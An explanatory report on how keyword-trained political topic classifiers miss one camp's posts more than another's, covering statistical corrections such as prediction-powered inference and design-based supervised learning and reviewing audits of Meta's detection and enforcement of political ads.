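Group-robust training concentrates on whichever group the classifier handles worst. For a topic classifier, the groups would be relevant Blue, relevant Red, irrelevant Blue and irrelevant Red posts. At every training step, one common method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. *Not Safe for All* (2026) applies it to a toxicity classifier with 12 groups that combine dialect and toxicity, with η = 0.01.

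The method sets the weights by how badly the classifier does on each group, whereas simple balancing sets them by group size. Suppose there are four groups, and relevant Red posts have a loss of 1.2 while the other three groups each have a loss of 0.2. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, the weight of the relevant Red posts would grow from 25% to about 48%. Once the losses are equal, the weights stop changing, so the relevant Red posts would keep their extra weight.

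On keyword-labelled data, a method that helps the worst-performing group could fail unnoticed. A classifier that copies the keyword list makes no errors on the training labels in any group, so there is no worst group to help. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a similar problem with applying group DRO to already trained classifiers, whose losses are often so low that the method barely changes them. Group DRO still generally corrected more than last-layer retraining did, sometimes with lower accuracy for the majority groups.

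Last-layer retraining is simpler. The researcher trains a classifier as usual, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer on a separate, better-balanced set of examples. BERT's final layer has only about 770 parameters per output, so a modest set can be enough.

Hill and colleagues investigated why this works by varying the size of the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the larger ones, both in the original training data and in the retraining set. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original data, so the benefit came mainly from the balance, not retraining itself. On a language inference dataset, however, accuracy for the worst-performing group fell as the groups approached equal size.

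Ravuru and Srivastava replaced group labels with cues they had discovered automatically. On online comments, last-layer retraining raised BERT's accuracy in its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. On language inference, the same method lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust, and no single method was best on both tasks. For a topic classifier, campaign hashtags could similarly replace camp labels when authors' camps are unknown, though they would miss authors who don't use them.

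Retraining the last layer on hand-labelled posts could be especially useful, because it would correct the labels and the balance together. But this depends on the frozen layers having learned to represent the topic. If they learned little beyond the keyword list and one camp's style, retraining the last layer would not help much.

Some methods avoid group labels during training. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) combines weighting with a procedure for selecting causal features, and reports results that sometimes rival those of methods with group labels. Sun and Troitskii start from a fine-tuned model, break the change in its weights from fine-tuning into components, and keep only the largest 5% to 20%. This reduced the accuracy gap between groups by 23% to 68% and lowered overall accuracy by less than 2 points.

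Choosing how many components to keep still requires a test set with known groups. The method also can't separate the topic from the shortcut if fine-tuning taught the model only the shortcut. In the experiment where a marker identified every negative review, discarding components improved accuracy only by undoing the fine-tuning. Much the same might happen with a model that has only memorised a keyword list, in which case prompting the original model with a definition would be simpler.

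### Choosing a remedy

A researcher who is still collecting data should ask people from both camps for keywords and also label posts that match none of them, using a language model if human annotators would cost too much. This addresses the cause of the bias, and it works even if she doesn't know which camp each post's author belongs to.

If she has to use existing keyword-labelled data and knows the camps, balancing is the sensible first step because it takes little effort and has predictable effects. If she can also get a few hundred relevant posts labelled by hand, last-layer retraining is probably the best next step. The evidence comes from tasks other than topic detection, but average accuracy has dropped only slightly where the method worked. Adversarial training is riskier but worth trying with BERT-like models on balanced data. The results for GloVe and ELMo are a reason to keep the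 original classifier until the new one has passed a recall test in each camp.

Invariant risk minimisation suits a researcher who has several sources with different biases and expects to use the classifier on data with yet another bias, such as posts from a new platform. If the new posts will resemble the old ones, the method probably isn't worth the loss of ordinary accuracy.

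## How do these errors distort research on political debate?

Researchers often use topic classifiers to compare political camps, such as how much each one posts about immigration or how many of those posts support deportation. If the classifier detects one camp's posts more easily, the comparison can show a difference that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Researchers can often correct for this without retraining the classifier, but they need hand-labelled posts from the right sample.

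### Unequal recall changes who seems to dominate

Suppose Blue and Red authors each wrote 10,000 posts about immigration, and a classifier has a recall of 80% for Blue and 50% for Red. Ignoring false positives, it collects 8,000 Blue posts and 5,000 Red ones. The collection is 62% Blue, although each side wrote half the posts. The usual margin of error on that 62% is less than 1 percentage point because it accounts only for chance, not for the classifier's errors.

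Dividing each camp's count by the classifier's recall for that camp corrects the count, since 8,000 / 0.8 and 5,000 / 0.5 both equal 10,000. If some of the collected posts are irrelevant, the researcher first multiplies each count by the classifier's precision for that camp.

Recall is itself an estimate, so the corrected shares are uncertain too. Suppose recall is estimated from a random sample containing 100 relevant posts per camp. The standard error is then 0.04 for Blue and 0.05 for Red, or 5% and 10% of their recall values. The relative error of the Blue-to-Red ratio is about √(0.05² + 0.10²), or 11%. The corrected Blue share is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 55%. With 400 relevant posts per camp, the interval would narrow to between 47% and 53%.

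Changes in recall can also look like changes in the debate. If Red authors adopt a new slogan and their recall falls from 80% to 50% between January and June, they will seem to discuss immigration over a third less, even if they discuss it just as much. Recall measured in January can't correct the count for June.

### Correcting a published ratio

Ceron and colleagues' study of AI training data shows how much such a correction can matter. In a sample from one large web dataset, their classifier labelled 18,196 documents left-leaning and 10,260 right-leaning, a ratio of 1.77. Their 95% interval of 1.73 to 1.82 accounts for sampling error but not for the classifier's errors.

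Dividing by the classifier's recall on news articles (59% for left-leaning texts, 75% for right-leaning ones) raises the ratio to 2.25, far outside the published interval. Using its recall on web documents (81% and 89%), which are closer to the study's data, gives 1.95. Because the web-document test was small, the recall-corrected ratio could plausibly lie between 1.7 and 2.2. The study doesn't make these corrections.

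False positives could matter as much. The classifier labelled about 445,000 of the sampled documents neutral. If it had also mislabelled 4,500 neutral documents as left-leaning and another 4,500 as right-leaning, about 1% in each direction, removing them would raise the original ratio to 2.4. We can't tell from the precision measured on news articles whether this happened, because 39% of those articles were neutral, compared with about 94% of the web documents.

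### The posts that get through are not typical

Dividing by recall corrects the number of posts but not their content. A classifier trained on Blue-leaning keywords finds Red posts more easily when their wording resembles Blue posts, and authors who choose different words often hold different opinions. In this invented example, half of the relevant Red posts use wording common to both camps and half use typically Red wording:

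| Wording of Red posts | Relevant posts | Share supporting deportation | Recall | Posts found | Found posts supporting deportation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to both camps | 5,000 | 30% | 80% | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Typically Red | 5,000 | 90% | 20% | 1,000 | 900 |
| All | 10,000 | 60% | 50% | 5,000 | 2,100 |

Of the 5,000 relevant Red posts the classifier finds, 2,100 (42%) support deportation, compared with 60% of all relevant Red posts. Dividing both counts by the camp's recall of 50% doubles them, so the share stays at 42%. If 10% of Blue posts support deportation and the classifier finds a representative selection of them, the measured gap between the camps is 32 percentage points, while the true gap is 50.

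Weighting by the recall for each kind of wording would work here, because 1,200 / 0.8 + 900 / 0.2 = 6,000. But the researcher would have to know which wordings matter and how often the classifier finds each one, and weighting can't correct for a wording that the classifier never finds.

The same selection can affect tone or the measured political divide, as one-sided keywords did in Di Bona and colleagues' Polish data. It can make the camps look more alike, but it can also exaggerate the divide. If the classifier finds Blue posts mainly by their slogans, the ones it collects may be more extreme than the average Blue post.

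### Correcting model labels with a random sample

To solve this problem, the researcher needs hand labels for a random sample that includes posts the classifier rejected. Better labels for the collected posts wouldn't solve it, because even perfect labels for the 5,000 Red posts would give 42%.

High overall accuracy doesn't remove the need for such a sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows that a model whose errors average zero can still mismeasure the gap between two groups. If the groups are equally large and the model overestimates one group's value by 3 points and underestimates the other's by 3, the measured gap is wrong by 6 points.

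Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many model labels with a few hand labels. For a simple share, the estimate is

average model label in the large set − average of (model label − hand label) in the hand-labelled sample

Labels are 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. The second term measures the model's average error, and subtracting it removes the bias.

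Suppose 20% of Red posts in a political forum concern immigration. A classifier with a recall of 50% marks 11% of 100,000 Red posts as relevant. People then label a separate random sample of 1,000 Red posts and find 220 relevant ones, slightly more than the expected 200. The classifier marks 120 of the same 1,000, so its average error is 0.12 − 0.22 = −0.10. Subtracting this error from 0.11 gives an estimate of 21%, compared with 22% from the hand labels alone. The estimate is lower because the classifier marked a larger share of the sample (12%) than of the 100,000 posts (11%), which suggests that the sample contained too many relevant posts.

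The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[variance of (model label − hand label) / n + variance of model label / N]

Here n is 1,000 and N is 100,000, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.11/1,000 + 0.098/100,000), or about 2.1 percentage points. With hand labels alone, the margin would be 2.6 points, and reducing it to 2.1 would take about 550 more labels. To compare the camps, the researcher makes one such estimate for each and subtracts one from the other.

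The method doesn't require a fair or accurate model, but a poor one can widen the interval. A formula in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* by Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) implies that yes-or-no model labels help only if marked posts are at least 50 percentage points more likely to be relevant than unmarked ones, assuming people label only a small fraction of the data. In the example, the figures are 92% and 12.5%, so the labels help. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that reduces the model's influence when its labels are uninformative, so the estimate is never worse than one from hand labels alone, at least in large samples.

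Song and colleagues list three conditions for the basic method:

- The hand-labelled posts must be a random sample of the same population as the rest.
- The model must have trained on other data. Reusing the hand-labelled posts for training makes its errors look too small and the interval too narrow.
- The information that the model and the analysis need must be available for every post.

### Sampling rare posts more often

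When relevant posts are as rare as in the archive from earlier, a simple random sample is inefficient. Design-based supervised learning, or DSL, lets the researcher sample some posts more often than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each post's label with

g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here Y is the hand label, and g is a prediction of Y based on the model's label and other information about the post. R is 1 if the post has a hand label and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the researcher would select that post for hand labelling.

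In that archive, a Red post that was 90% likely to be relevant scored only 0.135. Suppose g is also 0.135 for 100 such posts, and people label a random ten of them:

| Posts | Number | Value for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hand label | 90 | 0.135 | 12.15 |
| Labelled relevant | 9 | 0.135 + 10 × 0.865 = 8.785 | 79.07 |
| Labelled irrelevant | 1 | 0.135 − 10 × 0.135 = −1.215 | −1.22 |
| All | 100 | | 90 |

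The total is correct even though the prediction was badly wrong. The individual values are meaningless as labels, but the researcher can average them or use them as the outcome in a regression, for example to estimate how relevance varies with the author's political camp.

DSL requires that π be known and above zero for every post. Sampling by score band meets this condition if every band gets some hand labels. Labelling only keyword matches doesn't, because posts without a keyword have no chance of being selected. To prevent overfitting, DSL also requires that the program that computes g be trained on different hand-labelled posts from the ones it is predicting.

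In the deportation example, annotators would record whether each sampled post is relevant and, if so, whether it supports deportation. DSL can then estimate the number of relevant posts (10,000) and how many of them support deportation (6,000), which gives the correct share of 60%. If the sample came only from the 5,000 collected posts, DSL could correct errors in the opinion labels but would still give 42%.

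### How well the corrections work on political text

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested DSL on bills in the US Congress, to see how a bill's topic related to its sponsor's party, chamber and ideology. GPT-3, an early large language model, labelled whether each of 10,000 bills was about the economy. Only two methods gave low bias and valid intervals: DSL and using hand labels alone. When half the bills were about the economy, DSL's typical error was 14% smaller than that of hand labels alone.

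*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. Even with the best models tested, about 31% of conclusions differed from those based on hand labels. Missed differences were more common than false ones. In one task, judging whether tweets were relevant, 16% of conclusions were wrong even though the F1 score was 96%. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but this result shows that even a few errors can matter if they fall unevenly across the groups being compared.

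DSL and a similar correction greatly reduced false findings in these tests, but they could miss many more real differences than simply mixing hand and model labels did. On average, 1,000 hand labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%, which is a good reason to spend money on hand labels first. But the datasets had at most 10,000 texts, so 1,000 hand labels often covered a large part of them. Model labels have more to add in an archive of millions. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found that corrected estimates tended to improve as the number of model-labelled texts grew.

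They also found that the corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. DSL was more accurate on average than prediction-powered inference, but on a misinformation dataset it was less accurate than hand labels alone, for reasons they couldn't identify. Researchers who use DSL should also calculate the result from hand labels alone and look into any large disagreement.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found that the choice of labelling model could reverse the direction of a result. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) made the estimates valid again but less precise, and combining several open models recovered much of the lost precision.

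Combining models without hand labels is riskier, because models often make the same mistakes. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) tested whether YouTube replies to satirical news videos were more rational than replies to other news videos. It used four models, with up to five prompts each, to label 2,459 replies. Hand labels showed no significant relationship between satire and rationality, but every combination of model and prompt showed a positive one. Where the labels differed, the models agreed with each other more than with the human coders.

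The definition in the prompt also changed the result. Most combinations of model and prompt had an accuracy of 84% or 85%, including those whose prompt followed the original study's codebook. Yet most of them gave a correlation significantly different from the one based on hand labels. The only prompt that avoided this difference with every model used a definition from another study and classified more replies as rational. For this concept, choosing the model and prompt with the highest F1 would have tended to increase the bias.

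### When hand labels are uncertain too

All these corrections treat hand labels as the truth. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They had 13 language models label texts from 14 political science studies, and also labelled the texts themselves, working separately. All but one older model agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and the texts that the coders disagreed about tended to be the ones that the models disagreed about. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement.

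Some apparent model errors are therefore reasonable readings of ambiguous texts. But overall agreement can't replace a comparison by political camp. If the coders share a narrow idea of what counts as immigration, DSL will reproduce that idea precisely.

An expert can reduce this problem by reviewing some of the hand labels. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend DSL to studies in which ordinary coders label a random sample and an expert reviews a random subset of it. When the coders' labels contained useful information, this reduced the typical error in their experiments by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels. Every label must have some chance of being reviewed, including those on which the coders agree, because coders can make the same mistake.

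### What to report

A study should publish its full keyword list, who suggested the words, and how many posts each word matched in each camp. It should also give the collection date, because posts disappear unevenly. Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, used keywords to build sets of tweets from an archive that still included deleted ones, then tried to download the same tweets in October 2021. Only 15% of the tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory were still available, compared with 61% of a random sample. In almost all the sets on controversial topics, the remaining tweets leaned further left than the original set. Recall measured on the remaining tweets would not reveal this loss.

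Readers need to know how the researcher chose the posts in the hand-labelled sample, each post's chance of selection, the written definition of relevance and how often the annotators agreed. The researcher should report recall and precision separately for each camp, with the counts used to calculate them. A reader can work out the margin of error from "Red recall was 50%, based on 100 relevant posts", but not from "accuracy was 95%".

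Studies should report their main result with and without correction. Baumann and colleagues also recommend choosing models and prompts before the analysis and reporting every combination tried, because trying several and publishing only one makes it easy to find a false effect.

A researcher who can't measure recall in each camp can at least report how unequal it would have to be to overturn the finding. A collection of 8,000 Blue and 5,000 Red posts could come from an evenly split debate if Red recall were five eighths of Blue recall, for example 50% for Red and 80% for Blue.

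## What do they mean for platforms that detect political content?

Researchers can correct a biased count afterwards, but a platform acts on individual posts. If it wrongly restricts one author's post and wrongly leaves another's alone, the number of restricted posts is correct, but both authors are treated wrongly. How much harm this does depends on what the platform does with posts it identifies as political.

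### Disclosure, bans and demotion

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, requires anyone placing a US ad about elections, politics or social issues to confirm their identity and declare who is paying. It sometimes blocks such ads too. *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a block on new US ads of this kind from 27 October to 3 November 2026, the last week before the midterm elections. Ads that had already run could continue.

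According to *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising, Meta finds these ads through advertisers' own declarations, automated checks and manual review. The automated checks cover an ad's text, images, video and targeting, and they matter most when the advertiser doesn't declare it.

Meta has also limited how many political posts people see. Its *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) and later updates describe this policy, including a Facebook setting added in 2024 for users who wanted more politics. Meta changed the policy in January 2025. Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all* quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, as writing that it had proved "impractical to draw a red line" around political content. In *Our Approach to Political Content*, last updated in September 2025, Meta says it will treat political posts more like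 other posts. Instagram and Threads users can still ask for less political content, so Meta still has to identify political posts. Its errors probably now matter most for users who have changed the setting.

The same error has different effects under each rule:

| Rule | Political post that the classifier misses | Non-political post that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Runs without showing who paid | Comes down, although the rule doesn't apply to it |
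| Ban | Runs despite the ban | Can't run |
| Demotion | Keeps its normal audience | Reaches fewer people |

A platform rule that limits all political posts can favour one group if the classifier misses more of that group's posts. Suppose Blue and Red authors write equally many political posts with equally large audiences, and the platform halves the audience of every post it flags. If the classifier flags 80% of Blue's political posts and 50% of Red's, Blue's posts keep 60% of their total audience and Red's keep 75%. Blue's share of the audience for political posts then falls from 50% to 44%, and Red's rises to 56%.

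If a classifier has low recall for Red political posts, a research archive built with it will understate how much Red authors post about politics. On a platform that demotes political content, the same low recall makes Red authors more visible relative to Blue authors, because a smaller share of their political posts is demoted. A platform that trained its classifier on Blue-leaning keywords would therefore put Blue authors at a disadvantage, and the disadvantage would grow if the classifier also flagged their non-political posts because of their style.

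### What an audit of Facebook found in 2020 and 2021

The most detailed audit of political ad detection is several years old, so it is evidence about Facebook's past systems rather than the ones Meta uses today. For *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues collected 33.8 million ads between July 2020 and February 2021 from 215,030 pages that had each run at least one ad classed as political. They collected each page's active ads about once a day and checked every ad again 14 days after first seeing it.

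Advertisers had declared most of the 4.2 million political ads. Among the undeclared ads, Facebook flagged 72,678 as political after they had started running. Three of the researchers judged a random 300 of the flagged US ads by Facebook's definition. They agreed that 166 (55%) were not political and 65 were, but couldn't agree on the other 69.

The wrongly flagged ads included 73 for ordinary products or services and 24 related to COVID-19. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook*, published by the New York University group that took part in the audit, includes ads from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas and from a news app promoting a peanut butter pie recipe.

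Le Pochat and colleagues identified missed ads by checking who had placed them. Facebook required parties, candidates and similar organisations to declare all their ads, so the researchers treated an ad from one of these pages as missed if it was neither declared nor flagged. They found 116,963 such ads worldwide, 61% more than the number Facebook flagged. The true number was probably higher, because this method leaves out political ads from other advertisers.

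The researchers estimate from these counts a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.22 for undeclared ads. The precision estimate is generous because they applied the US rate of wrong flags worldwide and counted the disputed ads as correct. If only the 65 agreed ads counted as correct, precision in the US sample would be 0.22.

Some of the missed ads had little political wording. One from Senator Elizabeth Warren's page offered 20% off merchandise, and one from a page called Parsippany First read "Wake Up Parsippany!" A classifier that saw only the text could easily miss these, but checking who placed them would have identified them.

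Facebook missed under 1% of all political ads from political pages in the US, compared with 45% in Malaysia. However, these percentages include ads that advertisers had declared, which Facebook didn't need to detect. Among undeclared ads from political pages, it caught 416 of 11,356 in the US (3.7%) and 5,594 of 111,617 elsewhere (5.0%). The US figure was therefore low mainly because advertisers declared their ads, not because Facebook detected more of them once the ads were running. Facebook may have stopped more US ads before they ran, but the audit couldn't observe this. The company said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the US between March and the 2020 election because the advertisers hadn't completed its authorisation process.

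The audit shows that Facebook made many errors, at rates that differed between countries. It doesn't show that partisan wording caused them, because the researchers didn't compare parties or test different wordings. They attributed only six of the wrong flags to probable keyword matches, as with a shop called Mayors.

*How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (2022) found many political ads on Facebook, Google and YouTube that the platform had removed in some instances and left up in others. Because the ads were identical, these errors can't come from wording and must have another cause, such as the advertiser's history, the targeting or chance.

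### Missed ads under the European bans

Since October 2025, an EU regulation called the TTPA has required platforms to label political ads, archive them and publish information about spending and targeting. Politis' *Meta to Halt Paid Political Advertising Across the EU Starting October 6* notes that it applies only to advertising, not to ordinary posts. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) calls the requirements unworkable and announces that the company will stop accepting such ads. Google did the same, and TikTok has banned political ads worldwide since 2019.

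A ban depends even more on detection, because an advertiser can no longer declare a political ad and still run it. AI Forensics' *No Embargo In Sight* (2024), which analyzed ads in the EU since August 2023, estimated that Meta caught less than 5% of undeclared political ads. It also found that for 60% of the ads Meta did act on, the company's decision didn't follow its own guidelines.

The clearest evidence since the ban comes from the May 2026 election in Cyprus. Carolan (2026), in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, reports that researchers searched the platforms' ad libraries for the names of parties and 753 candidates and found at least 2,457 political ads that had passed Meta's checks. Meta removed less than 1% of the identified ads while they were still running. Within 30 hours of a meeting between Meta and the researchers, 687 takedown notices appeared.

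The 1% leaves out ads that Meta rejected before they ran, which the researchers couldn't count, so it isn't Meta's overall recall. Searching for names also misses issue ads that mention no candidate or party. But many of the ads came from candidates' official accounts, so Meta could have found them without judging their wording. Google verifies advertisers' identities, and the researchers found only one advertiser that had broken Google's ban, with 15 ads.

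Identity checks work less well when the advertiser is unknown. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections*, from the same research project, identifies five anonymous operations that placed more than 450 political ads. A platform still has to examine the content of ads like these to detect them.

The problem extends beyond Cyprus. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that Irish politicians' ads were still running in September 2026 and that Meta rejects such ads when someone points them out.

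### Do the errors favour a party?

None of these audits compares how often a platform misses or wrongly flags different parties' content. The figures from Hungary don't make that comparison either. Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site, reported in January 2026 that 14 candidates of the ruling party, Fidesz, had placed 181 ads that month. Meta classified only 19 of them as political. For January and February together, the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory cites a count of 457 political ads on Meta's platforms, 456 of them linked to Fidesz.

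Fidesz gained most from the weak enforcement, but this doesn't mean that Meta's classifier favoured it. The opposition candidates whom Lakmusz checked hadn't placed any ads, so Meta had none to miss. Comparing recall would require enough ads from both sides. Lakmusz also noticed no difference between the Fidesz ads that Meta removed and those it allowed. For example, Meta removed one candidate's post about a poll predicting a Fidesz victory, but allowed a similar post of hers a few days later.

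A ban can also affect parties unequally even if the platform enforces it perfectly. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) examines spending before Germany's 2025 election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms. Compared with the AfD, the Greens spent about ten times as much, and the two largest centrist parties each spent about five times as much. Losing access to ads therefore hurt the AfD's rivals more. A few hundred ads mentioning the AfD and the two centrist parties got through the ban, but they reached few people.

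Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Brazilian President Lula's campaign accused Meta in October 2026 of restricting his accounts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Electoral prosecutors replied that the errors had varied by candidate, which they thought undermined this explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

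This is a serious allegation of unequal treatment, but it isn't evidence about topic classifiers. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, attributes the restrictions on Lula's ad accounts to the company's fraud policies. In the US, Meta said its network security systems had caused the suspension of an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, a protest coalition.

Newer models may make fewer errors. Wallace reports that by June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. These averages don't show whether the remaining errors fall equally on each party. The Oversight Board complains that Meta has no public measures of how well its enforcement works during elections.

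*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) warns that finding no partisan difference in a small test doesn't prove that none exists. In the study, volunteers placed non-election ads on Facebook and Google during the 2018 US campaign. Facebook wrongly blocked 10 of 238, including ads for Veterans Day events and national parks, while Google blocked none. If a platform wrongly blocked 4% of one camp's ads and 8% of the other's, a test would need about 550 ads per camp to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

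### What counts as political?

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as political. Meta's US rules cover any ad by or about a candidate or party, any ad about an election, and ads on listed social issues that "seek to influence public opinion". The list includes civil and social rights, crime, the economy and education.

Vaccine notices can be hard to classify as political or not. A clinic's opening hours are health information, and a demand to end vaccine mandates is political. An ad urging parents to vaccinate their children could be either, depending on whether encouraging a medical decision counts as influencing public opinion. Excluding ads they classed as COVID-related, annotators in the 2022 audit judged 18 of the flagged health ads not political and disagreed about 4 others.

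They had more trouble with the flagged ads about the environment. They agreed that 4 were political but couldn't agree on 13. A climate charity may see its ad asking for donations to plant trees as conservation, while someone who opposes climate policy may see it as campaigning. Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* argues that a broad definition of "political" makes Meta's ban harmful to charities and others outside party politics.

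A post about gay rights raises a similar dispute. Facebook missed an ad from the Human Rights Campaign, a US advocacy group, inviting people to an online event celebrating LGBTQ equality. The auditors counted the ad as political because of who had placed it. Meta's list could also cover it under civil rights. But a person announcing a same-sex wedding is not usually trying to change a law, even if some readers would find the post political.

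Advertisers are less likely to declare borderline political ads than clearly political ones. Sosnovik and Goga (2021), in *Understanding the Complexity of Detecting Political Ads*, studied 63,400 Facebook ads that volunteers had labelled. Advertisers did not declare 4% of the strongly political ads and 26% of the marginally political ones. Charities and advocacy groups placed more of the undeclared borderline ads, so some of these omissions were probably honest disagreements rather than attempts to evade the rule.

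To separate a disputed definition from classifier error, an auditor has to apply the platform's definition first, even if she disagrees with it. In this invented example, Blue and Red advertisers each place 1,000 ads:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Political under the platform's definition | 300 | 200 |
| Political ads flagged | 270 | 120 |
| Other ads flagged | 35 | 16 |
| All ads flagged | 305 | 136 |

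The platform flags 169 more Blue ads than Red ones. A perfect classifier would have flagged 300 Blue ads and 200 Red ones, so 100 of the 169 are there because more Blue ads than Red ones meet the definition of political. The other 69 come from the classifier's errors. It catches 90% of the political Blue ads but only 60% of the political Red ones, and it also wrongly flags more non-political Blue ads than Red ones.

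Someone who thinks the definition is too broad could object to the 100, and fixing that would mean changing the rule. Retraining the classifier would address only the 69. The auditor can repeat the labelling with a narrower definition, such as elections and parties only, to see how much of the gap comes from including social issues.

### What an outside auditor would need

This calculation requires a random sample of all the platform's posts or ads, including those it didn't flag. It also requires the exact definition the platform was using when it made each decision, with any examples it gave to its reviewers or models. Independent annotators with mixed political views can then label the sample without seeing the platform's decisions.

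Public records don't provide such a sample. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.58 billion moderation actions that eight large platforms reported to an EU database around the 2024 European elections. They found that reported enforcement didn't change significantly around the vote and that earlier concerns about the database's transparency persisted. A list of actions also can't show how many political posts a platform missed.

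Ad archives can help, but archives of political ads leave out any that the platform failed to identify. Le Pochat and colleagues had to collect active ads from Facebook's website because its automated search service returned only ads already known to be political. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, reported in 2026 that Meta had since made its EU archive of political ads less usable by merging it into its general archive, and that Google had closed its archive of past political ads.

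For each sampled item, the auditor would also need the classifier's original output, any later human decision, the policy applied and the result of any appeal. Otherwise she couldn't tell whether a classifier, a reviewer or an unrelated fraud check had caused a restriction. For ads, she would also need to know which the advertiser had declared as political and which the platform had rejected before they ran.

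To compare camps, the auditor must know each author's political affiliation, which is sensitive information for ordinary users. She could start with registered candidates, whose parties are public, though a classifier may handle their posts better than ordinary users' posts. To find out whether wording causes a gap, she would also need to test the platform's classifier on pairs of posts that differ only in wording.

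The labelling would be fairly cheap. If 18% of posts are political, as Zaman and colleagues estimated, about 1,600 random posts per camp would be enough to distinguish 80% recall from 70%. Three judgements per post would cost about $1,300 in total at the rates Stanley and colleagues paid.
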